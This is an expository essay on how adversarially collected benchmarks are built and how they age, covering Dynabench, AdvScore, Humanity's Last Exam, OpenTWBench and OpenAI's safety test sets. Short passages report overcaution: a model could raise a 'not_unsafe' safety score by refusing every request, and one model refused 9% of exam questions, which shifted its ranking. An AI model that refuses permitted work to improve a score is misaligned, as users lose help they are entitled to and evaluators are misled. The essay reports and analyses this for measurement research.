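Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether training on adversarial questions makes a model better in general. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, which had similar accuracy, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All the groups wrote five questions per passage for the same 10,000 passages and marked the phrase that answered each question. Each passage was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

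Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those working with a model earned another $0.15 for each question the model answered incorrectly. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and collected more than 150,000 questions from 741 writers. It randomly assigned writers to work with or without a model, so differences between the sets of questions come from the model's presence and the bonus, not from the choice of writers or passages.

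Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same writers had produced. The third contained ordinary questions. They built three similar sets for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions each, and trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set.

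The results for RoBERTa show the general pattern. The scores are percentages of answers that exactly match the marked phrase.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
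| DROP, also adversarially collected | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped models on other adversarial tests, including ones that other people had written against other models, so the models had learned more than the particular failures in their training sets. But they did worse on most other material. On nine of the 12 outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used to test BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones, and on six the difference was more than ten points.

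Part of the harm came from keeping only the failures. Training on the random sample preserved nearly all the benefit on adversarial tests and almost closed the gap with ordinary questions on SQuAD. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. One reason may be that a training set made only of failures contains few date questions. In their validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample and 50 among those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so few date questions fooled it.

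Mixing in older data did not always prevent the harm. RoBERTa scored 61.9% on SQuAD after training on 23,100 existing questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its score to 58.2%, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it to 66.6%.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions against models that never changed. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the 20-round study described in the discussion of diversity above, suspected that many rounds would give a different result. Both teams included Douwe Kiela, who led the Dynabench paper.

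The researchers gave crowdworkers ten passages from old books and asked for statements that each passage did or did not support. One group worked without a model, one worked against a fixed RoBERTa model, and one worked against a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. After other workers checked the labels, 6,900 to 7,700 statements per group remained.

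The researchers and five colleagues also wrote a test of 1,000 statements about the same passages without using a model, and later dropped 21 that too few people labelled correctly. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements did best on this test. It then stopped improving, while the models trained on adversarial statements kept improving. After 20 rounds, training on the statements collected against the changing model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones. It also beat training on the statements collected against the fixed model, so updating the model between rounds helped.

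The best model scored 84.4%, while people scored 93.2%. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judge them better value for a large collection because adding more ordinary ones had stopped helping much.

Several differences between the studies explain how both results can hold:

- **Rounds.** Kaushik and colleagues ran one round, and ordinary data was also ahead early in the longer study.
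- **Density.** The longer study ended with about 700 training statements per passage, compared with about three questions per passage in the set that fooled BERT. A few odd examples can mislead a model, while hundreds may cover most of what a passage allows people to ask.
- **Selection.** Wallace and colleagues trained on every verified statement, including those that had not fooled the model. Their data therefore resembles Kaushik and colleagues' random sample more than the set of failures.
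- **The test.** Wallace and colleagues' main test used the ten training passages. On two outside tests, all three kinds of data left the model about as accurate as it had been before the 20 rounds.

Because of the last difference, the longer study shows only that a long loop can repair a skill within a narrow domain, not that the repair extends beyond it. Wallace and colleagues hope that collecting on this scale for many more passages would improve models broadly, though that would cost far more.

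They also tested whether the data helped a model that had not been used to collect it. ALBERT, a newer model, scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements and 85.8% after training on those written against the changing RoBERTa. This was a 16% reduction in errors, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, so some of the benefit seems to have been specific to the model that people were trying to fool.

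### Why progress can stall

Shirali and colleagues describe the loop mathematically to find out whether it can go on improving models indefinitely. They start with an ordinary training set and a larger task, which contains every question that matters. In the simplest version, some model could answer the whole task perfectly. Each round then has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that makes errors on at most a share ε of the current training data.
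2. Annotators search the whole task and return an even sample of everything that the model gets wrong.
3. The next round's training data combines the original data and the failures from every round so far, all in equal parts.

At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each answer. Step 2 generously assumes that annotators find all of a model's failures, while real annotators find only some. Shirali and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately, because a limit on the loop is more worrying if it holds even with perfect annotators.

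Three rounds bring a large gain. Suppose ε is 1%, the task has 100,000 questions, the original data is typical of the task, and the three models are called A, B and C.

- A gets at most 1,000 questions wrong.
- Half of B's training data consists of A's failures. B errs on at most 1% of the combined data, so it errs on at most 2% of either half. It therefore repeats at most 20 of A's errors, though it may get up to 2,000 questions wrong in all.
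- C's training data has three equal parts, so C errs on at most 3% of each. It repeats at most 30 of A's errors and 60 of B's.

The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 20 + 30 + 60 = 110 questions. The error rate has fallen from at most 1% to at most 0.11%. In general, the error rate after three rounds is at most 11ε².

More rounds don't guarantee a similar gain, because earlier data makes up a shrinking share of the training set. After 20 rounds of collection, the original, ordinary questions are just one of 21 equal parts. A model that errs on 1% of the whole set could err on 21% of any one part, including those original questions. Shirali and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

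They prove that, for any number of rounds from three up and any way of weighting the data, some task and some sequence of models leave the vote with an error of at least ε²/8, which in the example is about one question in 100,000. No number of rounds can therefore guarantee an error arbitrarily close to zero. Progress can still continue after the third round, since the vote could improve from 110 errors to about one.

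A worst case may be rare in practice, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on the inference dataset SNLI. They used only examples that one trained model had classified correctly, which made a perfect score possible. Across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that began badly tended to stay bad even after extra rounds.

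Wrong labels make the problem worse. If more than a share ε of the task has random labels, no model can learn those labels, so annotators keep returning those examples as failures. The examples soon make up a substantial part of the training data. Faulty questions build up as described earlier, but here the next model also trains on them.

A hierarchical design can do better. The organisers run the three-round loop and treat its models' combined vote as a single model. They collect that combined model's failures, run another three-round loop on data that includes them, and then repeat these two steps once. The final answer is the vote of the three combined models. With suitable starting data, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube of ε. Shirali and colleagues had hoped for the fourth power but prove that this design can't guarantee it.

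The design needs nine rounds of collection instead of three, and the organisers can't run the loops side by side because each one depends on the failures of the one before. Another layer would bring the total to 27 rounds. The longest study that Shirali and colleagues knew of, by Wallace and colleagues, had 20.

That study is consistent with the theory, even though its models kept improving well after the third round. Its annotators wrote 55 statements per passage in each round, so they needed many rounds to find what ideal annotators would find in one.

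### What became of Dynabench

Facebook AI launched Dynabench to make this loop a permanent part of research. *Introducing Dynabench* (Meta AI, 2020) proposed judging a model by how easily people can fool it instead of by its score on a fixed test. If models improved, people would fool them less often, and the platform would switch to a stronger model before the old examples became too easy.

Four tasks were running by the time of the 2021 paper. The error rate in the table is the share of all examples that fooled the model and that other people confirmed as valid.

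| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues caution that the rates may not be comparable across tasks, because the models and writing interfaces differ. Comparisons over time have the same problem. A falling rate could mean the model has improved or the new writers are less skilled, and a rising rate could mean writers have learned the model's habits.

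They also expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool. Writing and checking an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, whose three rounds Dynabench continued, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They argued that the extra cost would be worthwhile if the benchmarks lasted longer.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform with a service that runs uploaded models and measures their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy. Researchers could then test an old model on new data without relying on its developer's figures. *Dynatask* (2022) added software that let other researchers set up their own tasks.

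MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, then took over development of Dynabench. When it announced the move, it reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples. It also planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition on dataset quality, which broadened the platform's purpose beyond fooling models. MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups.

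MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* said on its page that it planned to add three new Dynabench tasks a year. As of November 2024, it still listed finding a "sustainable funding model" among its objectives. Dynabench had produced a large body of data and continued after its original sponsor no longer controlled it, but it lacked the steady funding that continual collection needs.

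The cost of human writers remains an obstacle for such projects. *YourBench* (2025) describes collection with people in the loop as expensive and slow to scale, and favours having language models write the questions. Other benchmarks are updated without anyone having to fool a model. *DeepFact* (2026) cites some that add questions about recent events and others that draw new prompts from real conversations. *DeepFact* also repeatedly checks and corrects its own answer key, which addresses the faulty labels that would otherwise accumulate over repeated rounds of collection.

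### Questions near each model's limit

A builder can also keep a test informative by choosing questions that a model sometimes passes, instead of questions that it failed. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, May 2026) introduced Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method meant to find questions that a given model passes about half the time.

The method places models and questions on one scale. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance that the model passes is

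1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes half the time, and a model one unit above it passes 73% of the time. The information one attempt gives about the model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one attempt at a question of matching difficulty gives as much information as about 25 attempts at a very easy one.

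Wang and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by having nine open-weight models try it 40 times each. They kept a question if at least one model passed it on 20% to 80% of its tries. This left between 183 and 416 questions in each of four areas: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and keeping a correct answer when a user objects.

A new model first gets questions chosen to match its estimated ability. If the model is stronger or weaker than all nine reference models, a search program writes new questions, for instance by adding constraints to an instruction, until it has about 50 near the limit of the model's ability. The nine reference models then answer these questions as well, so that the questions can be placed on the existing scale. The test can therefore grow as models improve, and old results remain useful.

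The method avoids two of the problems with ordinary screening. Forty attempts per question leave much less room for retest gain. The method also scores each model by its position on the scale rather than its share of correct answers, which would be near 50% for every model given well-matched questions.

Wang and colleagues tried the short adaptive test on five models from families outside the reference group. For models whose ability fell within the reference range, scores on the short test differed from those on the full question set by about a quarter of a unit on average. The short test was much less reliable outside that range. Phi-4-reasoning-plus's score for holding to a correct answer was 1.78 on the short test and 3.13 on the full set. Adding fifty new questions brought the two scores closer together, to 2.35 and 2.96.

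The formula assumes that the same questions are hard for every model, which is only partly true. Removing one of the nine reference models barely changed how the questions ranked by difficulty, but their difficulty values moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as chance would explain.

A model's quirks can also affect the search for its limit. The program found refusal questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B passed about half the time, although the scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%. These questions were apparently harder for that model than for others of the same ability, which resembles the own-vote penalty. The nine reference models have at most 72 billion parameters, and the scale has not been tested on the strongest commercial models.

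### Safety tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI has built some of its safety tests from earlier models' failures. It reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests and risks. In the 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that recent models had nearly saturated its standard test of requests for disallowed content. It planned to replace that test in its reports with a harder set called Production Benchmarks.

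In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes the conversations in this set as representative of production data, meaning real use of its products. In its 2026 cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, it instead calls them representative of *challenging* examples from production. OpenAI says it built the set around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic".

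To see what such a test can show about overall safety, suppose that a model takes part in a million conversations, that 10,000 of them are the difficult kind in the test, and that the test is a fair sample of those 10,000.

| Model | Safe replies on the test | Unsafe replies in 10,000 difficult conversations | Unsafe replies in 990,000 others | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 2,000 | 99 | 0.21% |
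| New model, unchanged elsewhere | 90% | 1,000 | 99 | 0.11% |
| New model, worse elsewhere | 90% | 1,000 | 1,485 | 0.25% |
| New model with a lower score, perfect elsewhere | 75% | 2,500 | 0 | 0.25% |

OpenAI's warning matters because the old model gives unsafe replies in 20% of the test but only 0.21% of all conversations. If a new model scores ten points higher on the test and nothing else changes, unsafe replies fall by almost half overall. But if its unsafe rate in the other conversations rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, a change too small for most tests to detect, it would be less safe overall despite its higher score.

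A drop in the test score is harder to offset in this example. The old model gives only 99 unsafe replies outside the difficult conversations, so even eliminating all of them could not make up for a drop of more than one point. This would not hold if many unsafe replies came from conversations unlike those in the test.

The calculation also assumes a fair sample, but a set built from failures isn't one. As with M and N, a new model that gives just as many unsafe replies overall could look far safer than the old one because it fails in different conversations. "Built around" failures may mean something looser than keeping only failures, in which case the effect on OpenAI's figures is probably smaller.

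OpenAI takes the scores of older models in these tables from their latest versions, and it notes that the results vary somewhat. It is therefore safer to compare models within one card, because an older card may have scored the predecessor using a different version of the model or the test.

A set of ordinary conversations would help reveal a decline elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. Developers can use the challenging set to check whether a known weakness has shrunk and the representative set to estimate how often users get an unsafe reply, provided the representative set is large enough to catch rare events.

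A model can also raise its safety score by refusing too much. The main measure on the Production Benchmarks, "not_unsafe", checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra replied more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from production and from people hired or invited to provoke failures. It also reported that Astra refused fewer harmless requests, so blanket refusal is unlikely to explain the gain.

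Whether such a gain is a repair or a patch depends partly on what the developer had seen before training ended. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated the section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The update identifies which tests OpenAI built after training. Those tests could not have guided the training, so good results on them are better evidence of a general repair.

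The same update cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even if 300 tests fairly sample ordinary conversations and none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

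## How these benchmarks have aged

Collecting new failures takes people, money and a platform, so most builders stop after one or a few rounds, and the questions then stay the same while the models change.

### Three ways to age

A fixed set of questions can lose its value in three ways:

- **The questions become easy.** The best models answer most of them correctly, so the test no longer shows what models can't do.
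- **The ranking breaks down.** Better models no longer score higher than worse ones, because their scores have converged or because something other than ability decides the order.
- **The score changes its meaning.** Models gain points through a clue, a leaked answer or plain recall, although the builder wanted to measure something else.

A benchmark's difficulty and its ability to rank models can change separately. If three models score 95%, 88% and 80% on a large test, the questions have become easy but the test still separates the models. If all three score 50%, the questions are still hard but the test no longer ranks the models. HellaSwag continued to separate small models from large ones even though many of its questions could be answered from the endings alone. ImageNet-A became easy once classifiers were better than the one used to select its images.

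A screened benchmark may also rank models badly when it is new and better as it ages. In Phang and colleagues' 2021 tests on Adversarial NLI, released in 2019, the stronger models scored well above chance in round 1, but most models still scored near chance in rounds 2 and 3. The later rounds were still difficult but could not yet rank most models. A round can rank models only when their scores are clearly above chance and not yet close to the maximum.

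The models in that study had not trained on Adversarial NLI, so they could not have learned its writers' habits. Their rise above chance in round 1 therefore probably reflects better inference, and the score still measured that ability.

### Measuring age against people

A falling failure rate shows that models have changed, but not whether the questions were a fair test to begin with. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, therefore use people as the point of comparison. They argue that a good adversarial question is one that people can answer and models can't. Their measure, AdvScore, falls as this gap closes. They applied it to four datasets, using answers from ten models released between 2020 and 2024 and, by the abstract's count, 9,347 human responses. (The main text gives 10,391 responses for one dataset alone.)

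AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It adds one number to the formula behind Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, so the chance that a person or model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))).

The extra number, γ, is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Sung and colleagues give "What is a capital of Georgia?" as a question with low discrimination. Both Atlanta and Tbilisi are correct answers, so knowing more doesn't help much.

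Once a program has estimated these numbers from everyone's answers, AdvScore takes three steps:

1. Find the margin, μ. Take the average ability of the people who are above average among people, and do the same for models. The margin is the first group's predicted chance of success on the question minus the second group's.
2. Apply a discount for ambiguity. Take the people whose ability is at least one standard deviation above the human average, and measure how widely their predicted chances of success vary. This is δ, and the margin is divided by 1 + δ.
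3. Add a bonus for questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Multiply by 1 + κ, where κ rises from 0 towards 1 as the question gives more information about ability.

A question's AdvScore is therefore μ(1 + κ)/(1 + δ), and a dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions.

Suppose skilled people have ability 1, skilled models have ability 0, and a question has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination (γ) 2. The people's chance of success is 73% and the models' is 27%, so the margin is 0.46. The total information in this formula equals γ, so κ is 1 − e^(−γ), or 0.86. With a δ of 0.05, the AdvScore is 0.82. If later models reach an ability of 1.5, their chance of success on the same question rises to 88%, above the people's 73%, so the margin falls to −0.15 and the AdvScore to −0.27.

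| Dataset | Kind of question | Margin (μ) | Separation (κ) | Discount (δ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia written with models at hand | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Quiz questions written to fool a model | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Claims to judge true or false | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge in two steps | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

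Sung and colleagues also recalculated the AdvScores year by year, adding models as they appeared. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA's score fell the least.

The table shows that a benchmark can become easy for models compared with people and still separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Bamboogle has done this, with a κ as high as AdvQA's. FM2 has also become easy for models compared with people, and it separates test-takers poorly. However, κ covers people and models together, so a dataset that separates crowdworkers well may not separate the best models.

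AdvScore provides little evidence about the third kind of ageing. Sung and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at checking facts, or may have seen questions like FM2's in training, and either would lower the score in the same way.

### What AdvScore can't separate

AdvQA was built by the same researchers who created AdvScore, and they offered prizes of $500, $250 and $100 to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. Five experienced trivia writers produced 399 questions in spring 2023. An editor and the players in a later tournament removed bad questions, leaving 182. While writing, the five could see answers from DistilBERT and T5 and results from two search systems, all far weaker than GPT-4. AdvQA's durability is therefore poor evidence that strong screening models make a benchmark last. Careful writing and editing are at least as likely to explain it.

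AdvQA is also the youngest of the four. TrickMe dates from 2019, so by 2024 five years of new models had come out since its release, compared with about one year for AdvQA. The AdvQA values for 2020 to 2022 describe models that predate its questions. The early part of every trend also rests on few models. The 2020 value comes from a single system, the document retriever DPR, and 2021 and 2022 each add one model. DPR was also one of the search systems that AdvQA's writers worked against. This probably raised AdvQA's 2020 score and made its later decline look larger, so it does not explain why AdvQA declined least.

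A deeper limitation of the formula is that it gives every question in a dataset the same sign whenever γ is positive, because the sign of the margin then depends only on which group has the greater overall ability. The margins turn negative when the skilled models overtake the skilled people on the dataset as a whole, even if people still do better on some of its questions. For example, one Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. About 45% of people and 17% of models answered it correctly, yet its AdvScore is −0.37.

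Sung and colleagues take such cases as a sign that raw success rates mislead. Another reading is that one scale of difficulty doesn't fit people and models equally well. Adversarial collection is meant to find questions that are easy for people and hard for models, which a single scale describes poorly.

The discount for ambiguity has a similar weakness. It uses the experts' predicted chances of success, which differ most on questions that sharply separate better experts from weaker ones, whether or not the wording is ambiguous. In the table, the benchmarks with the lowest and highest κ also have the lowest and highest δ. The effect is small, since even Bamboogle's δ reduces its score by only about a tenth.

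The human groups also differ, since trivia teams and crowdworkers answered AdvQA but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. One reply to a Bamboogle question about who directed the highest-grossing film was "No idea". Stronger players might have kept Bamboogle's margin positive for longer, so a negative score means only that models have outperformed the people tested.

### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to late 2026

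When Humanity's Last Exam launched in January 2025, the best screening model scored 8.0%. By the summer of 2026, the best models answered more than half of its questions correctly. Testing conditions varied, so the scores below show the direction of change better than its exact pace.

| Date | Model | Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, a screening model | Full set | 8.0% | not tested |
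| 2025 | GPT-5 | Full set | 25.3% | not listed |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text only, original answers | 40.4% | not listed |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Full set | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| By August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, developer's figure | Exam as run by Anthropic | 59.0% | not listed |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, with a fallback model | 2,158 text-only questions | 55.5% | not listed |
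| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions | 68% | not listed |

Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on Phan and colleagues' exam when it had tools to search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for signs that Claude had found an answer in such a source. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. These steps reduce the risk from leaked answers, but a score with search still measures research as well as knowledge, so it should not be plotted on the same line as scores without tools.

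Even without tools, Claude Fable 5's score depends on the test conditions. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* quotes 59.0% from Anthropic's own table. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, listed 55.5% on its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* in August 2026. It used only the text questions, took one answer to each, and allowed Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 53% and a refusal rate of 9%. If those refusals counted as errors, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered.

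The choice between these scores affects the ranking. On the August leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 5 by 0.6 points, less than the margin of error on a test of that size. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions, a share far larger than its lead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* found that across several benchmarks Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures. The order at the top therefore depended partly on a developer's safety rules and on how the tester scored refusals.

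The exam still separated lower-scoring models well, and better than it had at launch. When every model scored below 10%, much of the difference between them could have been retest gain or the penalty from their own votes. Scores between 25% and 60% leave far more room to tell models apart.

### What the exam measures now

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the exam's organisers. HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, which models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations.

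| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | HLE-Diamond overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not listed | not listed | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | not listed | not listed | 37% |

The 68% is not directly comparable with the earlier scores because the set of questions has changed. The division between reasoning and knowledge is also new. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on reasoning, so Opus's lead comes entirely from knowledge questions. A reader who takes the exam as a test of expert reasoning would wrongly conclude that Opus reasons better. If models keep improving faster at reasoning, gaps in overall score will increasingly reflect differences in the models' knowledge.

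Faulty questions also change what the score means. Suppose that 15.4% of the original answers are wrong, which is Phan and colleagues' estimate of the share that experts dispute, and that no model ever matches a wrong answer. At launch, o1 missed 92% of the questions, and about one miss in six would have come from a faulty answer. Claude Mythos Preview with tools missed 35.3%, and about 44% of those misses would have. The true share is lower, because experts may be wrong and models match some faulty answers, as the HLE-Verified results suggest. But the share still rises as models improve, because each improvement removes sound questions from the list of failures and leaves faulty ones behind, so ageing itself screens for faulty questions.

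Akhtar and colleagues describe a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. They cite a report by OpenAI that, among the tasks models frequently fail, many have tests that reject correct solutions.

The exam also covers a shrinking part of what people want to know about expert ability. Its questions are closed and have short, known answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reports that they took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A model's score on the exam can't show whether it can do work of this kind.

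### OpenTWBench seven weeks later

Scores on OpenTWBench, the test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, left their intended range much sooner. Huang and colleagues fixed their panel of seven models on 24 August 2026. These models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%, the range the builders wanted, on the questions that at least one of them had missed. By 14 October, the public leaderboard had 108 models.

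| Score on the screened questions | Models |
|---|---|
| Above the panel's range | 22, of which 8 scored above 85% |
| Within the panel's range | 29 |
| Below the panel's range | 57 |

The best model scored 91.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark has two lifetimes. Its "calibration lifetime", which they put at about six weeks, is how long a stated range of scores remains true. Its "discriminative lifetime", which they expect to be much longer, is how long the test separates models.

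The six weeks may reflect the choice of panel more than the pace of progress. All seven panel models had open weights, and Google's Gemini models took the first three places on the leaderboard. The 108 models include systems released after August, but a strong commercial model that was already available could have beaten the range on the first day. Measuring ageing alone would require comparing models released before the freeze with models released after it.

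The ranking held up well. Scores still ran from 0% to 91.6%. Some of that spread was an artefact, because answers outside the required box get no credit. Among models that followed the format, scores still spanned 66 percentage points.

A scoring mistake affected OpenTWBench's leaderboard more visibly than the new models did. Until 14 October, if a model did not put its answer in the required box, the scoring program searched the response for an option letter, which favoured models that ignored the instructions. Correcting the mistake changed 185 of the 215 published scores on the benchmark's two main tests, 49 of them by more than ten points.

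Nobody screened the second of these tests against models, so it is a useful comparison. It draws on fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations. Across 107 models, the rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. A high correlation is easy to reach when models vary widely in ability, but it was still 0.89 among the twenty models that scored highest on the examinations. Screening has therefore not distorted the ranking much, at least when a builder keeps every question that one or more of seven models missed.

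There is also some evidence that the screened set still measures local knowledge and not only general ability. The seven leaderboard models with extra training on Taiwanese material ranked an average of 6.9 places higher on the everyday questions than on the examinations, while the other models ranked 0.5 places lower. Huang and colleagues don't consider the 6.9-place gain robust, because three of the seven models rarely used the answer box and scored near zero on both tests. When the researchers accepted answers outside the box, the average gain was 15.6 places. On this evidence, the questions have become easy for the best models, but the set still ranks models sensibly and measures roughly what its builders intended.

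### Cutting out the easy questions

Maintainers can update an aging benchmark by removing the questions that models have mastered. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. At launch, seven leading models attempted each question five times. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 questions that all seven solved on every attempt and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra leads with 72%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 61%.

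If both models were among the seven, they would score about 84% and 78% on all 70 questions, and the cut would have widened the gap between them from about 6 points to 11. The shorter test costs less to run and leaves more visible room for improvement, but it would not compare the two models any more reliably, because the cut would have kept every question on which they differ and added none.

This lenient rule at least preserves the ranking of the seven screening models, since it removes the same 30 correct answers from each. But a model outside the panel may fail some of those 30 questions, and the shorter test would miss those failures. Other screened benchmarks have the same problem, and it grows each time the maintainers remove more questions this way.

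Adding questions avoids that problem. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, along with questions it had made public, whose answers could have leaked. It also revised ambiguous or wrong questions and added new ones. Scores on the new version averaged 2 points lower, with a median drop of 0.6 points. The refresh made the test only slightly harder, but it kept the results comparable with the old ones.

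### Do screened benchmarks last longer?

Screening should in principle extend a benchmark's life. If screening multiplies the best model's error rate by a constant factor m, and the best models' error rate halves every h months, the screened benchmark reaches any given error rate h × log₂(m) months later than the full pool would.

| Screening multiplies errors by | Extra life if errors halve every 12 months | Extra life if errors halve every 6 months |
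|---|---|---|
| 1 (failures don't transfer) | none | none |
| 1.57 (the most that OpenTWBench's rule allows) | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 20 months |

In the earlier example, where M and N each fail 30% of the pool and N fails 60% of M's failures, m is 2. It could be 10 if the screening model is 90% accurate and the same questions are hard for every later model. In practice, m tends to shrink as models improve and lose the weaknesses they shared with the screening model, so the real gain is smaller.

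The table also shows why comparing benchmarks by dates alone can be misleading. The same screening extends a benchmark's useful life by half as many months when progress is twice as fast. A benchmark from 2025 may therefore have a shorter useful life than one from 2019, even if its builders screened it better.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar and colleagues, is the most systematic comparison of benchmark lifetimes and covers 60 language benchmarks. Of those released within the previous 24 months, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those older than 60 months. The difference was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that considered all the factors together.

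The other predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly due to how the saturation index works. A larger test has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between the top models counts as less saturation. Screened benchmarks are smaller than the pools they come from, which would make them look more saturated on this index.

Akhtar and colleagues tested six explanations for saturation: secrecy, language, who wrote the questions, answer format, age and popularity, and whether a template generated the questions. None of the six concerns screening questions against a model. They suggest that adversarial and continually updated collections such as Dynabench may last longer, but this is a qualitative observation that they did not measure. Their sample also leaves out some short-lived benchmarks, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports,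 and a test that became easy within months would seldom have appeared in that many.

Several other differences could make a screened benchmark seem durable, including who wrote it. Specialists wrote Humanity's Last Exam, and trivia experts wrote AdvQA. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in expert-curated benchmarks than in others of comparable age, so experts' questions may last because they are hard, whether or not a model screened them.

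The study found no meaningful difference between 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 with open answers, even though guessing earns almost nothing on a short-answer test, so scores start lower and have further to rise.

It found none for secrecy either, which seems to count against Artificial Analysis's decision to base 60% of its index on private questions or withheld answers. But the comparison was too small to settle this, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so a simple count of saturated benchmarks could not have detected an effect even if secrecy prevented saturation completely.

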